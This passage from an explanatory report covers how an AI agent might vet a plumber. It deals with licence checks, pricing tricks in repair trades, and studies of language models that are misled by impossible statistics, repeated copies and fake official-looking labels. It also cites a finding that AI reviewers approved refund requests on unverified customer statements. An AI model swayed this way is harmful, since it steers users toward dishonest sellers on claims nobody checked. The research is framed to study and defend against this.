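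Workers' compensation insurance pays for injuries to a firm's workers. According to Kern County, contractors without employees can file for an exemption, which appears on the licence record. Roofers need the insurance even if they work alone. The agent can use this entry to check A's reviews. If A's 30 reviews in two months imply seven jobs every working day, A must have several plumbers. But if the record lists A as exempt because it has no employees, either the reviews don't reflect real jobs or A has workers it hasn't declared.

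A clean disciplinary record is only weak evidence, because almost every firm has one. CSLB revoked 215 licences in 2025, fewer than one for every 1,300 contractors (CSLB, 2026). Many complaints also stay off the record. According to the 2022 text on LegiPlex, the board discloses a complaint once it has referred the case for formal accusation, or once staff have found a probable violation serious enough for suspension, revocation or prosecution. CSLB's *Contractor's License Detail* warns that the record also leaves out court judgments that nobody reported to the board, and arbitrations unless the contractor fails to comply with the outcome. If a contractor's record shows an accusation, the agent should read it and tell the user that it is only an allegation.

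The board can also help after a bad job. In 2025 it closed 19,761 complaint investigations and obtained $30.2 million in repayments or corrected work. The average was about $1,500 per investigation, though many customers presumably got nothing.

### Stolen and borrowed licence numbers

*Fake Plumbing Contractor Arrested on Fraud, Burglary, and Elder Abuse Charges* (Belloli-Oster, June 2026) describes a case in Riverside, California. Police say a man took $1,000 from an 80-year-old homeowner and never came back to finish the job. The plumbing company didn't exist, and the licence number on the invoice allegedly belonged to a real contractor in another town.

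An agent that checked only whether this licence number was active would have approved the invoice. Comparing the business name would probably have revealed the mismatch, but a more careful thief could copy the name too. The agent should therefore call the phone number on the board's record, not the one on the invoice, and ask whether the firm sent the quote. In California, anyone who fraudulently uses a licence number that isn't their own faces a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7027.3*. These penalties don't deter everyone, as the man in Riverside was already on probation for similar crimes.

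A contractor can also borrow a licence with its owner's consent, which is harder to detect because the name, number and status on the contractor's record would all match. Every California licence depends on a qualifier, a person with the required knowledge and experience who must supervise the firm's work. CSLB's *California Licensed Contractor Newsletter* (2026) warns contractors about requests to "rent a qualifier", in which a firm uses someone's name but gives them little or no role. The agent could ask whether the qualifier will supervise the job or inspect it afterwards, and record the answer in the booking. If the firm lies, the user will have a written promise to show the board.

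### When the record is late, missing or unnecessary

If a qualifier leaves, the firm has 90 days to find a replacement before it risks suspension, so for a few months it may have an active licence but nobody qualified to supervise its work. CSLB also warns that a heavy workload may delay the entry of relevant information. Copies of the register, such as Prelien's, add another delay. Prelien's *Public CSLB records* advises users to confirm a contractor's status with the board because the status can change between updates. A platform's badge can also be out of date if the platform checked the licence only once, perhaps years ago.

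A lookup can fail even when the tradesperson is licensed, because the database may be offline. CSLB says its database is down for maintenance from 8 pm on Sunday to 6 am on Monday. If a water heater bursts on a Sunday night, the agent should tell the user that it couldn't check the licence, then check it in the morning before anyone installs a new one.

Some jobs don't need a licence. Contra Costa News' *Walnut Creek Unlicensed Contractor Sting Operation Nets 1 Arrest, 13 Citations* (2025) gives California's current limit for unlicensed work as $1,000 for labour and materials together. A's $900 quote is below the limit, but A would normally still need a licence, because California also requires one for smaller jobs if they need a building permit or if the contractor employs other people, and replacing a water heater normally needs a permit. For an exempt job, such as changing a tap washer,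 an agent that insisted on a licence would needlessly rule out capable people.

Other places have no state register to search. According to Farronato and colleagues, Colorado, New York, Texas and Wyoming let cities and counties license many occupations. The platform they studied verified only state licences, so a professional with a valid city licence couldn't get a badge. The agent first has to find out which authority licenses this trade at this address. In the UK, plumbers don't need a general licence, but anyone who works on gas appliances must be on the Gas Safe Register. Where no licence exists, the agent should leave licensing out of the comparison and look at permits, insurance and past work instead.

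### What to make of Plumber A's number

California requires licensed contractors to show their licence number in all advertisements, so printing one doesn't make A unusually open. A missing number would be a stronger signal. B's record is better evidence because the agent has found B's name next to an active licence in the licensing board's records. The agent should also check that the licence covers plumbing and that its issue date is consistent with six years of reviews.

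If A's licence number is registered under a different name, there may be an innocent explanation, such as the owner holding the licence personally and trading under another name. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of firms print a number that isn't theirs, and that the name fails to match for 90% of those firms and for 20% of honest ones. A mismatch then raises the chance that A is misusing a number from 5% to about 19%. That is too high to book A without checking further, but A is still much more likely to be honest than not, so the agent should ask A for the exact name on its licence and look for A's trading name on that record. If A can't explain the mismatch, the agent should drop A, however cheap the quote.

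A newly issued plumbing licence in A's name would be consistent with A being a young firm with low overheads. If the board has suspended the licence, the agent should rule A out for now. Even an active licence that matches in every detail doesn't explain how A can replace a water heater for little more than half of B's price. California caps the down payment at 10% of the price or $1,000, whichever is less, so an agent with access to the user's bank account should send A no more than $90 before the work begins.

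## Price quotes in repair trades where the customer cannot judge the work

Even if A's licence is genuine, the agent has to find out whether A's $900 quote covers the same job as C's $1,600 or B's $1,700. The heater may not need replacing, in which case paying even the cheapest quote would waste money.

### Three ways to cheat on a repair

Drivers are often told to ask for the old part back after a repair. A returned part suggests that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows cars can see whether it was faulty. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses this advice to introduce the ways a seller of a credence good can cheat. A plumber can overtreat by doing more than the customer needs, such as replacing the tank when only a valve leaks, or undertreat by doing too little, such as tightening a fitting on a tank that has rusted through.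 The plumber can also overcharge by billing for work not done, such as a new relief valve when the old one is still in place.

In the model, the customer notices only undertreatment, a repair that does too little to fix the fault, because the heater still leaks. In practice, customers can miss undertreatment too, for example when a flue still draws badly.

### When competition keeps a plumber honest

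Suppose that fixing a valve costs a plumber $100 in parts and time, and replacing a tank costs $1,200. If the plumber charges $250 for the valve and $1,700 for the tank, the profit is $150 on the valve and $500 on the tank. The plumber then makes $350 more by telling a customer with a leaking valve that the tank has failed and replacing it.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can remove this temptation if customers have at least one of two protections. The first is verifiability, which means that the customer can confirm what work the seller did. It rules out overcharging. The seller could still do too much or too little, but customers who know the seller's costs can work out which job earns more, and they avoid sellers who have a reason to mislead them. Only sellers with equal markups keep their customers:

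$$p_{\text{tank}} - c_{\text{tank}} = p_{\text{valve}} - c_{\text{valve}}$$

where *p* is the price and *c* the cost. With a $150 markup on the valve, the tank would have to cost $1,350.

The other protection is liability, which means that the seller has to fix the problem. It rules out undertreatment. If customers can't verify the work, they expect a bill for a tank whatever the plumber does, so competing plumbers end up charging one flat price for any leak:

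$$p = c_{\text{valve}} + h\,(c_{\text{tank}} - c_{\text{valve}})$$

where *h* is the share of leaks that need a new tank. If that share is 40%, the flat price is $540. A plumber on a flat price would only lose money by installing a tank that nobody needed. If customers have neither protection, the plumber does the cheap job and bills for the expensive one.

| Form of cheating | What prevents it | What the agent can ask for |
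|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | The customer can verify the work | Photos of the installed parts to compare with the invoice |
| Undertreatment | The seller is liable for the result | A permit inspection and an enforceable warranty |
| Overtreatment | The seller earns no more from the bigger job | A diagnosis from someone who won't do the replacement |

The argument holds only if customers know what each job costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is unrealistic. An agent can look up the retail price of a heater, but it can only guess how many hours the job takes. Flat prices also fail if a second diagnosis is cheap. A rival can offer valve repairs for $150 and turn away tank replacements, leaving the flat-price plumber to do only $1,200 jobs for $540 each. Agents that make it easier to shop around would speed this up.

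Many repair firms charge the same hourly rate for every job, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest may be a form of equal markup. An hourly rate probably discourages unnecessary work best when a plumber is busy, because the hours spent replacing a tank unnecessarily could have gone to another paying customer. A plumber with no other work booked has more to gain from a longer job.

### How the protections worked in the laboratory

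*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes an experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. With liability, they traded in 82% of possible cases and achieved 84% of the possible gains. With neither liability nor verifiability, they traded in 45% of cases and achieved 18% of the gains. Verifiability should have worked as well as liability but made almost no difference, as people traded in 50% of cases and achieved 16% of the gains.

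A follow-up experiment suggested why. Equal markups only remove the financial reason to cheat, and fewer than a quarter of the participants behaved as if they cared only about money. Some sellers treated buyers well at their own expense, while others were spiteful or disliked seeing the buyer do better. Liability worked even with such sellers because it prevented them from doing too little. In another test, 96 car mechanics behaved much as students had, although at first they were more inclined to do more work than needed.

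This is a reason for an agent to put more effort into securing an inspection or a warranty than into collecting photos. But liability was automatic in the laboratory, whereas a real customer may have to pursue a plumber for months. A permit inspection also doesn't protect a customer from buying an unnecessary heater if it is installed correctly.

When buyers could choose among four sellers and had neither protection, the average price of the expensive job fell from 7.3 to 5.7 units and trade increased. But undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, cancelling out the benefit of the extra trade. An agent that collects three quotes and takes the lowest could likewise get a lower price but less work than the repair needs.

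### What shops charge when they know more about the customer

The user asked the agent to get the heater "replaced", which is a diagnosis. If the agent passes that word on to the plumbers, they learn which job the user expects to pay for. Several field experiments measured how sellers use such information.

Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took identical computers with the same broken memory to 61 repair shops in Austria. All the customers asked for a receipt, but some also said that insurance would cover the cost. According to the University of Cologne's *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), the average bill was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it. Shops did needless repairs for five of the insured customers, whose bills averaged €200.58. On the 27 invoices that listed hours, the average repair time was 33 minutes without insurance and 61 minutes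 with it. The extra time accounted for about 70% of the price difference. When the researchers asked 15 shops for an explanation, most chose the answer that insured customers worry less about cost because someone else pays.

An agent should therefore ask for a written price before it mentions insurance. It shouldn't lie if the plumber asks who is paying, and the user must still follow the insurer's rules on repairs. Asking for an itemised receipt doesn't reveal that the user is insured, since the uninsured customers asked for one too.

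*Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) describes a later experiment in which the researchers loosened the memory in refurbished laptops and sent the laptops to 119 shops in five German cities. The proper repair was to push the memory back into its slots. Before each visit, the shop received an email that described the symptoms, either alone or with one more piece of information.

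| What the email added | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| A correct guess that the memory was the problem | €45 |
| A price limit of €50 | €47 |
| A wrong guess that the main board was the problem | €67 |
| A price limit of €200 | €87 |

The figure for the wrong guess excludes one bill of €450. The small increases for the correct guess and the €50 limit could be due to chance, but the two larger increases were not. Shops claimed needless extra work in 22% of the cases with a wrong guess or a €200 limit, compared with 7% of the others. Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain this, because 28 of 30 shops in a later survey said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose.

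Customers can't tell whether their guess about the fault is correct, so offering one was a mistake on average. An agent has the same problem if it works out a diagnosis from the user's description and sends it to the plumber. It would do better to report that water is collecting under the heater, attach a photo, and ask for the cause and the price of both a repair and a replacement. It should also keep the user's budget private. If the user is willing to spend $2,000, the agent can reject quotes above that figure without telling any plumber what it is.

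Sellers also respond to how well informed a customer sounds. In *Repairing the Damage* (2017), Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer had callers ask car repair shops for quotes. Callers who mentioned a higher benchmark price received higher quotes. Shops quoted women more than men when callers seemed not to know the going rate, but this difference disappeared when callers named a price. Kerschbamer, Sutter and colleagues took 348 undercover taxi rides in Athens. Drivers overcharged 23% of passengers who spoke English, but only 6% of those who spoke Greek. They also took longer detours with passengers who said they didn't know the city, whichever language the passengers spoke.

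An agent shouldn't write "my user knows nothing about plumbing", and it can leave out the user's name until it has a price. It is less clear whether the agent should name a benchmark price. A figure that is too high costs the user money, and in the laptop experiment even a sensible limit didn't lower the bill. Citing a price may help if the agent already has several comparable quotes, but guessing one from a national average is risky. All the customers in these experiments were people, and repair shops may treat an AI agent differently, perhaps because they expect it to know the market.

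### The value of a second opinion

A wrong diagnosis can be careless rather than dishonest. The economist Henry Schneider took a used Subaru to 40 garages after loosening the battery cable and draining some of the coolant. He told each garage that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. Only 27 garages reported the loose cable and 11 the low coolant, according to *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012). A mechanic had nothing to gain by ignoring a loose cable, so carelessness probably explains many of these failures. Kerschbamer and colleagues note that Schneider also found hardly any evidence that mechanics did better when they had a reputation to protect.

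A second opinion can catch both carelessness and dishonesty, but telling a shop about an earlier visit to another shop may raise the price. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *Reveal it or conceal it*, sent desktop computers with a fault that was harder to diagnose to 103 German repair shops. When customers mentioned no other shop, 76% of the shops fixed the computer, for an average of €189. When customers said that another shop had already looked at it, the success rate was about the same but the average price was €228, possibly because a customer who has already visited two shops seems likely to accept the next offer.

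Bindra and colleagues used these results to estimate the full cost of different strategies, including diagnosis fees and the €750 price of a replacement computer when a shop wrongly said the old one could not be repaired.

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Visit one shop and follow its advice | €277 |
| Visit a shop, mention an earlier diagnosis and follow its advice | €347 |
| Visit two shops, tell neither about the other and choose the cheaper | €223 |

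These figures are calculated rather than taken from the bills of customers who tried each strategy. Taking the lower of two repair prices saved only €27 on average, less than the €38 diagnosis fee. Second opinions still saved money because about one shop in eight told the customer to replace a computer that could be repaired.

A leaking water heater presents the same choice between repair and replacement. Suppose one plumber recommends a new tank for $1,700, and a second charges $80 for a visit that might show a $250 valve repair is enough. That finding would save $1,450 before the visit fee, so the visit is worth paying for if the chance of that finding is above 80/1,450, or about 5.5%. The agent should ask the second plumber for a diagnosis without mentioning the first plumber's diagnosis.

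Agreement between two plumbers is only limited evidence that their diagnosis is right. Bindra and colleagues discuss a theoretical model in which customers keep searching until two diagnoses match. This works in the model because there are so many possible faults that two careless guesses would never agree. But when a water heater is old, a careless plumber can easily guess that it needs a new tank, and a dishonest one can profit from saying so, which means two plumbers could agree and both be wrong. The agent should ask both for a photo of where the water is coming out.

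### What a $900 quote can mean

A could be able to do the whole job for $900, for example because it has no office, pays no lead fees or buys heaters in bulk. It could also have quoted for less work than B, such as connecting a new heater to the old pipes and leaving the old tank in the garage. A may have left out the permit by mistake, or it may not plan to get one. Finally, A could be using bait pricing, in which a firm quotes a low price to get into the house and raises it once the customer has little choice.

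Bait pricing works because changing plumbers becomes expensive halfway through a job. Suppose A drains and disconnects the old tank, then raises its price. B would still do the job for $1,700, but the user would also have to pay A $150 for its time and go two more days without hot water, which the user would pay $100 to avoid. A can therefore charge almost $1,950 before switching to B makes sense. Without the original bait, the user would never have paid more than B's $1,700.

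A firm can most easily quote a low price and then charge more if it won't have to deal with the customer again. This is even easier for the call centres behind the fake locksmith and plumber listings on Google Maps, because the person who quotes the price on the phone isn't the person who turns up at the door. An agent that ranks firms by their phone quotes, lowest first, would put such a firm at the top.

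Setting a price limit doesn't reliably prevent a higher bill. In the laptop experiment, about a third of the shops given a €50 limit charged more, even though the customer had asked them to get in touch if the cost would exceed it.

### Plumber A's price after correcting for scope

Suppose B's itemised quote includes the permit, removal of the old tank, and the valves, pipe connectors and drain pan that the new heater needs. The agent sends B's list of work, without the prices, to A and C. A replies that its $900 covers only the heater and the labour, and that it would charge another $150 for the permit, $100 for removal and $250 for the parts. C hasn't answered yet.

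| | Plumber A | Plumber B | Plumber C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quote | $900 | $1,700 | $1,600 |
| Permit | $150 | included | unknown |
| Removal of the old tank | $100 | included | unknown |
| Missing parts | $250 | included | unknown |
| Price for the same job | $1,400 | $1,700 | $1,600 to $2,100 |

The upper figure for C applies if C left out the same items as A and charges the same for them, so C could be cheaper or more expensive than B. AI models differ in how much weight they give to price, but any model using the first quotes would be comparing prices for different jobs.

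The correction cuts A's price advantage over B from $800 to $300, which reduces the extra risk worth taking to hire A. If bad work would lead to $4,000 of repairs, saving $800 makes up for a chance of bad work 20 percentage points higher than B's, but saving $300 makes up for only 7.5 points. With A's reviews in doubt and its licence number still unchecked, the agent could easily estimate A's extra risk to be between those figures.

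The agent can also learn from whether A will agree to a binding written price for the full list of work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that of 100 firms with quotes like A's, 60 are honest and 40 are bait pricers that plan to raise the price on site. If 54 of the honest firms and 8 of the bait pricers agree to a binding price, the share of bait pricers among those that agree is 8/62, or about 13%, down from 40%. Agreeing works like a costly signal, because an honest firm gives up little while a bait pricer gives up its extra profit. The agent should send photos or arrange a visit before asking, so that a careful plumber has less reason to refuse.

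A binding price also gives A less reason to overcharge and more reason to do less than the repair needs, because A keeps whatever it saves on parts and labor. The agent should therefore make the final payment conditional on the work passing the permit inspection.

### Whether a higher price buys better work

Even if a low quote is suspicious, the evidence gives little support for choosing B simply because it costs the most. After the first laptop experiment, Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops with the same loose memory to the 58 Berlin shops that had at least three online reviews. The worse-rated half charged €59.52 on average, compared with €43.48 for the better-rated half. The difference was only just statistically significant, but the first experiment had shown the same pattern, and the researchers predicted it before they collected the Berlin data.

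The reviews were mainly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked, and price played only a small part, which suggests that customers weren't simply giving cheap shops better ratings. Better ratings went with lower prices among the reviews that Yelp recommended as trustworthy, but with higher prices among those it didn't recommend. An agent that counted every five-star review could therefore be steered towards more expensive shops.

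Workmanship can vary more in replacing a water heater than in installing computer memory. Better parts and more careful installation cost more, and on Freelancer.com the more able programmers had slightly higher costs. But a bad plumber can quote $1,700 as easily as a good one. A high price would be a reliable signal if bad plumbers who charged it soon lost their customers, but most households replace a heater only about once every ten years, so a bad plumber has few repeat customers to lose.

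A low price isn't proof of bad work. Rasch and Waibel studied German garages and found that those with lower costs, which they took as a sign of competence, were less likely to overcharge. Kerschbamer and Sutter report from the same research that garages in financial trouble were more likely to overcharge. Only six of the 124 garages overcharged, so the evidence is weak.

An agent should therefore ask questions when a quote is unusually high or low. Regardless of the extra $100, B's quote is more convincing than C's because B has listed what the money pays for.

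### What to ask every plumber for

To make the quotes comparable, the agent can send each plumber the same request after the diagnosis:

- A written description of the work, including removal of the old tank and any changes to the pipes or flue. If one plumber recommends something the others left out, the agent should ask the others about it before it compares prices.
- The make, model and size of the heater, with a price for each major part and for labour. A 40-gallon heater for $900 isn't cheaper than a 50-gallon one for $1,000 if the household needs 50 gallons.
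- Who will apply for the permit, what it costs, and who will be there for the inspection.
- The length of the warranty on parts and on labour, and who pays for a return visit. A manufacturer may replace a faulty heater for free while the plumber charges several hundred dollars to install the new one.
- The size of the deposit, the dates of later payments, and what the user gets back after a cancellation. In California, a plumber who asks for half of a $1,400 job in advance is breaking the 10% limit on down payments.
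- Whether the price is binding, how long it remains open, and what could change it. The plumber should agree to stop and get the user's written approval before doing any extra work.

A detailed quote takes a plumber longer than giving a figure over the phone, and some good plumbers won't prepare one for a small job. For a $150 repair, the agent could settle for the call-out fee, the hourly rate and a promise to call before going over an agreed amount. That amount should be based on the diagnosis rather than on the most the user is willing to pay.

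## Unchecked credentials and repeated claims put before AI models

Even if A answers every question on that list, the agent will mostly have only A's word for it, and A's website adds more claims of the same kind. A careful person distinguishes what a business says about itself from what someone else has checked. In several experiments, AI models often failed to do this, even when they could recognise a bad claim in isolation.

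### Impossible statistics in a workplace discussion

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked each for its best estimate. In one scenario, investors want to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers put the figure between 80% and 85%, while an analyst says 49%. The other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the spread of a disease in a county.

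The researchers varied whether the analyst gave only the figure or also described a sensible method, with or without statistics. The most revealing version combined a sensible method with impossible statistics. With data on 2,400 accounts, an estimate of 49% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The analyst claimed a margin of 0.03 points, which would require data on millions of accounts.

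To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used an index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{model's answer} - \text{average of the others}}{\text{analyst's figure} - \text{average of the others}}$$

A model that ignores the analyst scores 0 and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. In the customer scenario, the other sources average about 82.3%, so a model that answers 54% scores 0.85.

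When the models reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, they identified the impossible margin 95% to 100% of the time. They did worse in the other scenarios. Five of the six usually recognised an implausibly strong correlation in the disease data, but all six usually missed an impossible p-value in the advertising data. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so the researchers counted only answers that named the actual flaw.

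This ability made little difference in the group chat. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the method increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. When Pradhan and Goley asked only which source was the most credible, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for an analyst who gave only a number, so the precise figures weren't simply pulling the estimates towards them. In the customer scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the margin in about 15% of its reasoning traces, but still endorsed the analyst in about two-thirds of those.

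Jargon that didn't suit the problem gave the analyst hardly any extra influence on the estimates. The models responded to whether the method sounded appropriate, without checking whether the numbers could be true. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest also had little effect, changing the index by only 0.018 on average, while a sensible method with valid statistics raised it by 0.445. This is worrying for an agent that reads plumbers' websites, because every plumber has an interest in what their own website says.

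Pradhan and Goley also examined two of the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. When a model read the claim alone, a probe trained on one scenario could usually separate valid from impossible statistics in another, scoring about 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the group chat, the average score fell to 0.52 for one model and 0.56 for the other. Any sign of impossible statistics that the probes could detect had therefore faded before the model began its answer.

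### What instructions to verify achieved

Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in several models, but in every model except Opus 4.5 it reduced the influence of valid ones by about as much. The researchers then tried a checklist of the kinds of error they had planted, which no real user could list in advance. The table shows the lone analyst's influence on the index before and after they added the checklist.

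| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. This seems a little harsh, since the gap between reliance on valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 kept nearly all of its reliance on the valid ones. But three of the models relied on impossible statistics about as much as before, or more, even with a list of what to look for. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent told to "check all claims carefully"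 will do so.

### Which kinds of source models prefer

An agent could also judge a claim by who makes it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 models with public weights. Each model saw two tables about the same fictional person, building or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose the right value. Since the researchers had invented everything, the model couldn't know the answer. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the model's choice changed:

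$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

If a model gives answer A a 50% chance when no sources are given, and 60% when A is attributed to a government agency and answer B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Ranking sources by type is sensible when hiring a plumber, since the licensing board's record should count for more than an anonymous post.

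Repeating a claim overturned the models' ranking of sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed models identical tables from two social media users and a different table from a government agency, every model favored the users' version, an average shift of 33.9 points. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favored the agency's version. Showing one user's table twice produced a shift of 30 points, although no additional user had confirmed it. The models apparently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

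Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually too little to restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model, it removed up to 79.2% of the effect of repetition when combined with a prompt about credibility, and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences. The training examples covered only newspapers and private individuals, but the improvement carried over to government agencies and social media users.

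The models in this study had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so an agent that can think and search may do better. The experiment also didn't test false attribution, because its sources were only names above tables. If Plumber A's website has a box headed "State Licensing Board: active", a model that trusts government sources may trust the box, even though anyone could have typed that heading. The agent has to record where it read a statement as well as whose name was on it.

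### When copies count as confirmations

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked four models to judge claims after reading short news reports of them. Eighty of the claims were lies about invented people. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of these lies. The table shows how many the models accepted after reading reports.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
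|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted most of the lies when given three copies of each from different outlets. Both accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a lie from a single report.

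Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most consistent use of information about where each report came from. It accepted none of the lies when a note stated that the copies all came from one wire story, and 1% when a table gave the same information without comment. But it also rejected every true claim about invented people when it saw the note. Gemini accepted about 64% of the lies when it saw a single report, so it should have accepted about as many here if it had simply counted the three copies as one. It seems to have treated the note as a warning. An agent that reacts this way could reject an honest plumber because a directory had copied the plumber's website.

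Rewording makes the problem harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when three reports stated it in different words, and AI can now reword a page in seconds. Metales and colleagues therefore tried removing copies. They inserted claims into real news articles, had an AI reword some of the articles to act as copies, and gave phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 67% to 14%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

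To detect reworded copies, the researchers compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in a later report with those in an earlier one:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{\text{items in the later report that the earlier one lacks}}{\text{all items in the later report}}$$

A report counted as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. This threshold caught 91% of articles that phi4 had reworded, but only 17% of those that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. The test also can't detect people who agree to tell the same lie without copying each other.

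### What AI referrals to doctors and nursing homes rely on

These experiments used invented facts or sources. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied a task closer to choosing a tradesperson. They asked models to recommend doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, then looked for each name in an official register.

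When an OpenAI model answered from memory, only 11% of the doctors it named matched a clinician in the right city. Of the names that didn't match, 46% belonged to a real clinician somewhere else. With web search, 64% of the doctors matched. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed providers who were in suburbs or had changed their names.

The model recommended better-than-average providers when its search reached official records. For nursing homes, 35.8% of its citations led to government websites, and the homes it recommended averaged 4.44 stars in the official ratings, compared with 2.88 for all homes in the same areas. For doctors, only 0.3% of citations led to government websites, and the model relied on marketing and booking pages instead. Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign that it chose better doctors than average. They couldn't trace which source led to which recommendation,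 so other differences between these markets may explain part of the contrast.

Marketing pages may also become more persuasive to AI. According to *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), people already rewrite web pages with statistics, quotations and authoritative formatting so that AI search tools select them. In Pradhan and Goley's tests, a source's influence came from a sensible method and precise numbers, whether or not the numbers were possible.

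### What carries over to tradespeople

None of these studies concerned contractors. The closest match is probably the claims about invented people, because a model is unlikely to have learned much about a small local plumber during training. Metales and colleagues found that models accepted true and false claims about unknown people at nearly the same rates. If this holds for plumbers, a model's finding A's website convincing is almost no evidence that the website is accurate.

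The workplace chats are less similar to hiring a tradesperson, because several sources in them disagreed about one number, whereas usually nobody contradicts what a plumber says about their own insurance. The effects could be much larger or smaller when the agent has only one account to read. The form of a claim may matter too, since invented awards and certifications barely affected the strongest models in the simulated contractor market. Many of the models studied are also no longer current, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

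An agent hiring a plumber can look up a licence or call an insurer, whereas most of the tested models had to judge a claim from the text in front of them. Searching is also cheap. Ibrahim and Zaki paid about eight cents per answer with search and one cent without.

### How to keep track of who checked what

The agent should split a website or message into separate claims and record who made each one and who checked it. For each check, it should also record the date and exactly what the checker confirmed. It should treat "licensed and insured" as two claims, because a licensing board may confirm the licence and know nothing about liability insurance.

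The agent should mark a fact as checked only after looking it up or getting confirmation from the body responsible for it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Follow-Up Effect* that AI systems reviewing refund and insurance requests sometimes approved them because of a customer's unverified statement, although the most advanced model they tested never did. They recommend that companies verify new evidence before adding it to the reviewer's fact sheet.

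A model's own explanation can't replace a log of its lookups. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, had seven models, most of them small, choose among invented doctors. The gender and ethnicity suggested by a doctor's name shifted the choices by one to three percentage points, but the models mentioned either in at most 0.03% of their stated reasons. An agent may likewise cite a valid licence as its reason for choosing a plumber when something else determined the choice. A log at least shows whether the agent read the licence record.

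It also makes sense to check facts one at a time before comparing plumbers, since models recognised impossible statistics much better when they saw a claim alone. Each question should be narrow and have a definite answer, such as "Does the board list this number under this name?", because models asked "Is anything wrong with this claim?" criticised everything.

When an agent finds repeated praise for a plumber, it should look for the earliest version and check whether later ones add anything. Suppose an independent recommendation is twice as common among sound plumbers as among unsound ones. If the odds that a plumber is sound start out even, one such recommendation raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%. An agent that mistakes three copies for three independent recommendations doubles the odds three times, to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the praise originally came from the plumber, the chance that the plumber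 is sound should stay close to 50%.

The same caution applies to official information. Ibrahim and Zaki found that some of the nursing-home citations led to commercial sites that repackage government data, much like the unofficial copies of California's licence register.

The agent should label each claim it could not verify, because a general disclaimer at the end is too weak. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) counts a recommendation as an endorsement even when the agent adds generic caveats, because the user still receives it. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest naming the kind of source behind each recommendation instead of giving a confidence score. For a plumber, the agent could write "I read this licence at the state board today" beside one fact and "The company says this, and I could not confirm it" beside another.

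An agent shouldn't treat an unverified claim as probably false, because most honest small firms make some claims that an agent can't confirm in a day. If a firm describes itself as friendly, the agent can ignore the claim without holding it against the firm. But if a firm says it is insured and won't name the insurer, the refusal is a reason for concern.

### Plumber A's website

Suppose A's website gives a licence number and says that A has liability insurance, a heater manufacturer's approval, a local award and a 98.7% satisfaction rate. Three business directories also mention the award. Before any lookups, the agent's record could look like this:

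| Fact | Who asserted it | Who checked it | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence number | A | Nobody yet | Reads the board's entry and compares the details |
| Liability insurance | A | Nobody yet | Asks for the policy number and contacts the insurer |
| Manufacturer's approval | A | Nobody yet | Looks for A on the manufacturer's own list of installers |
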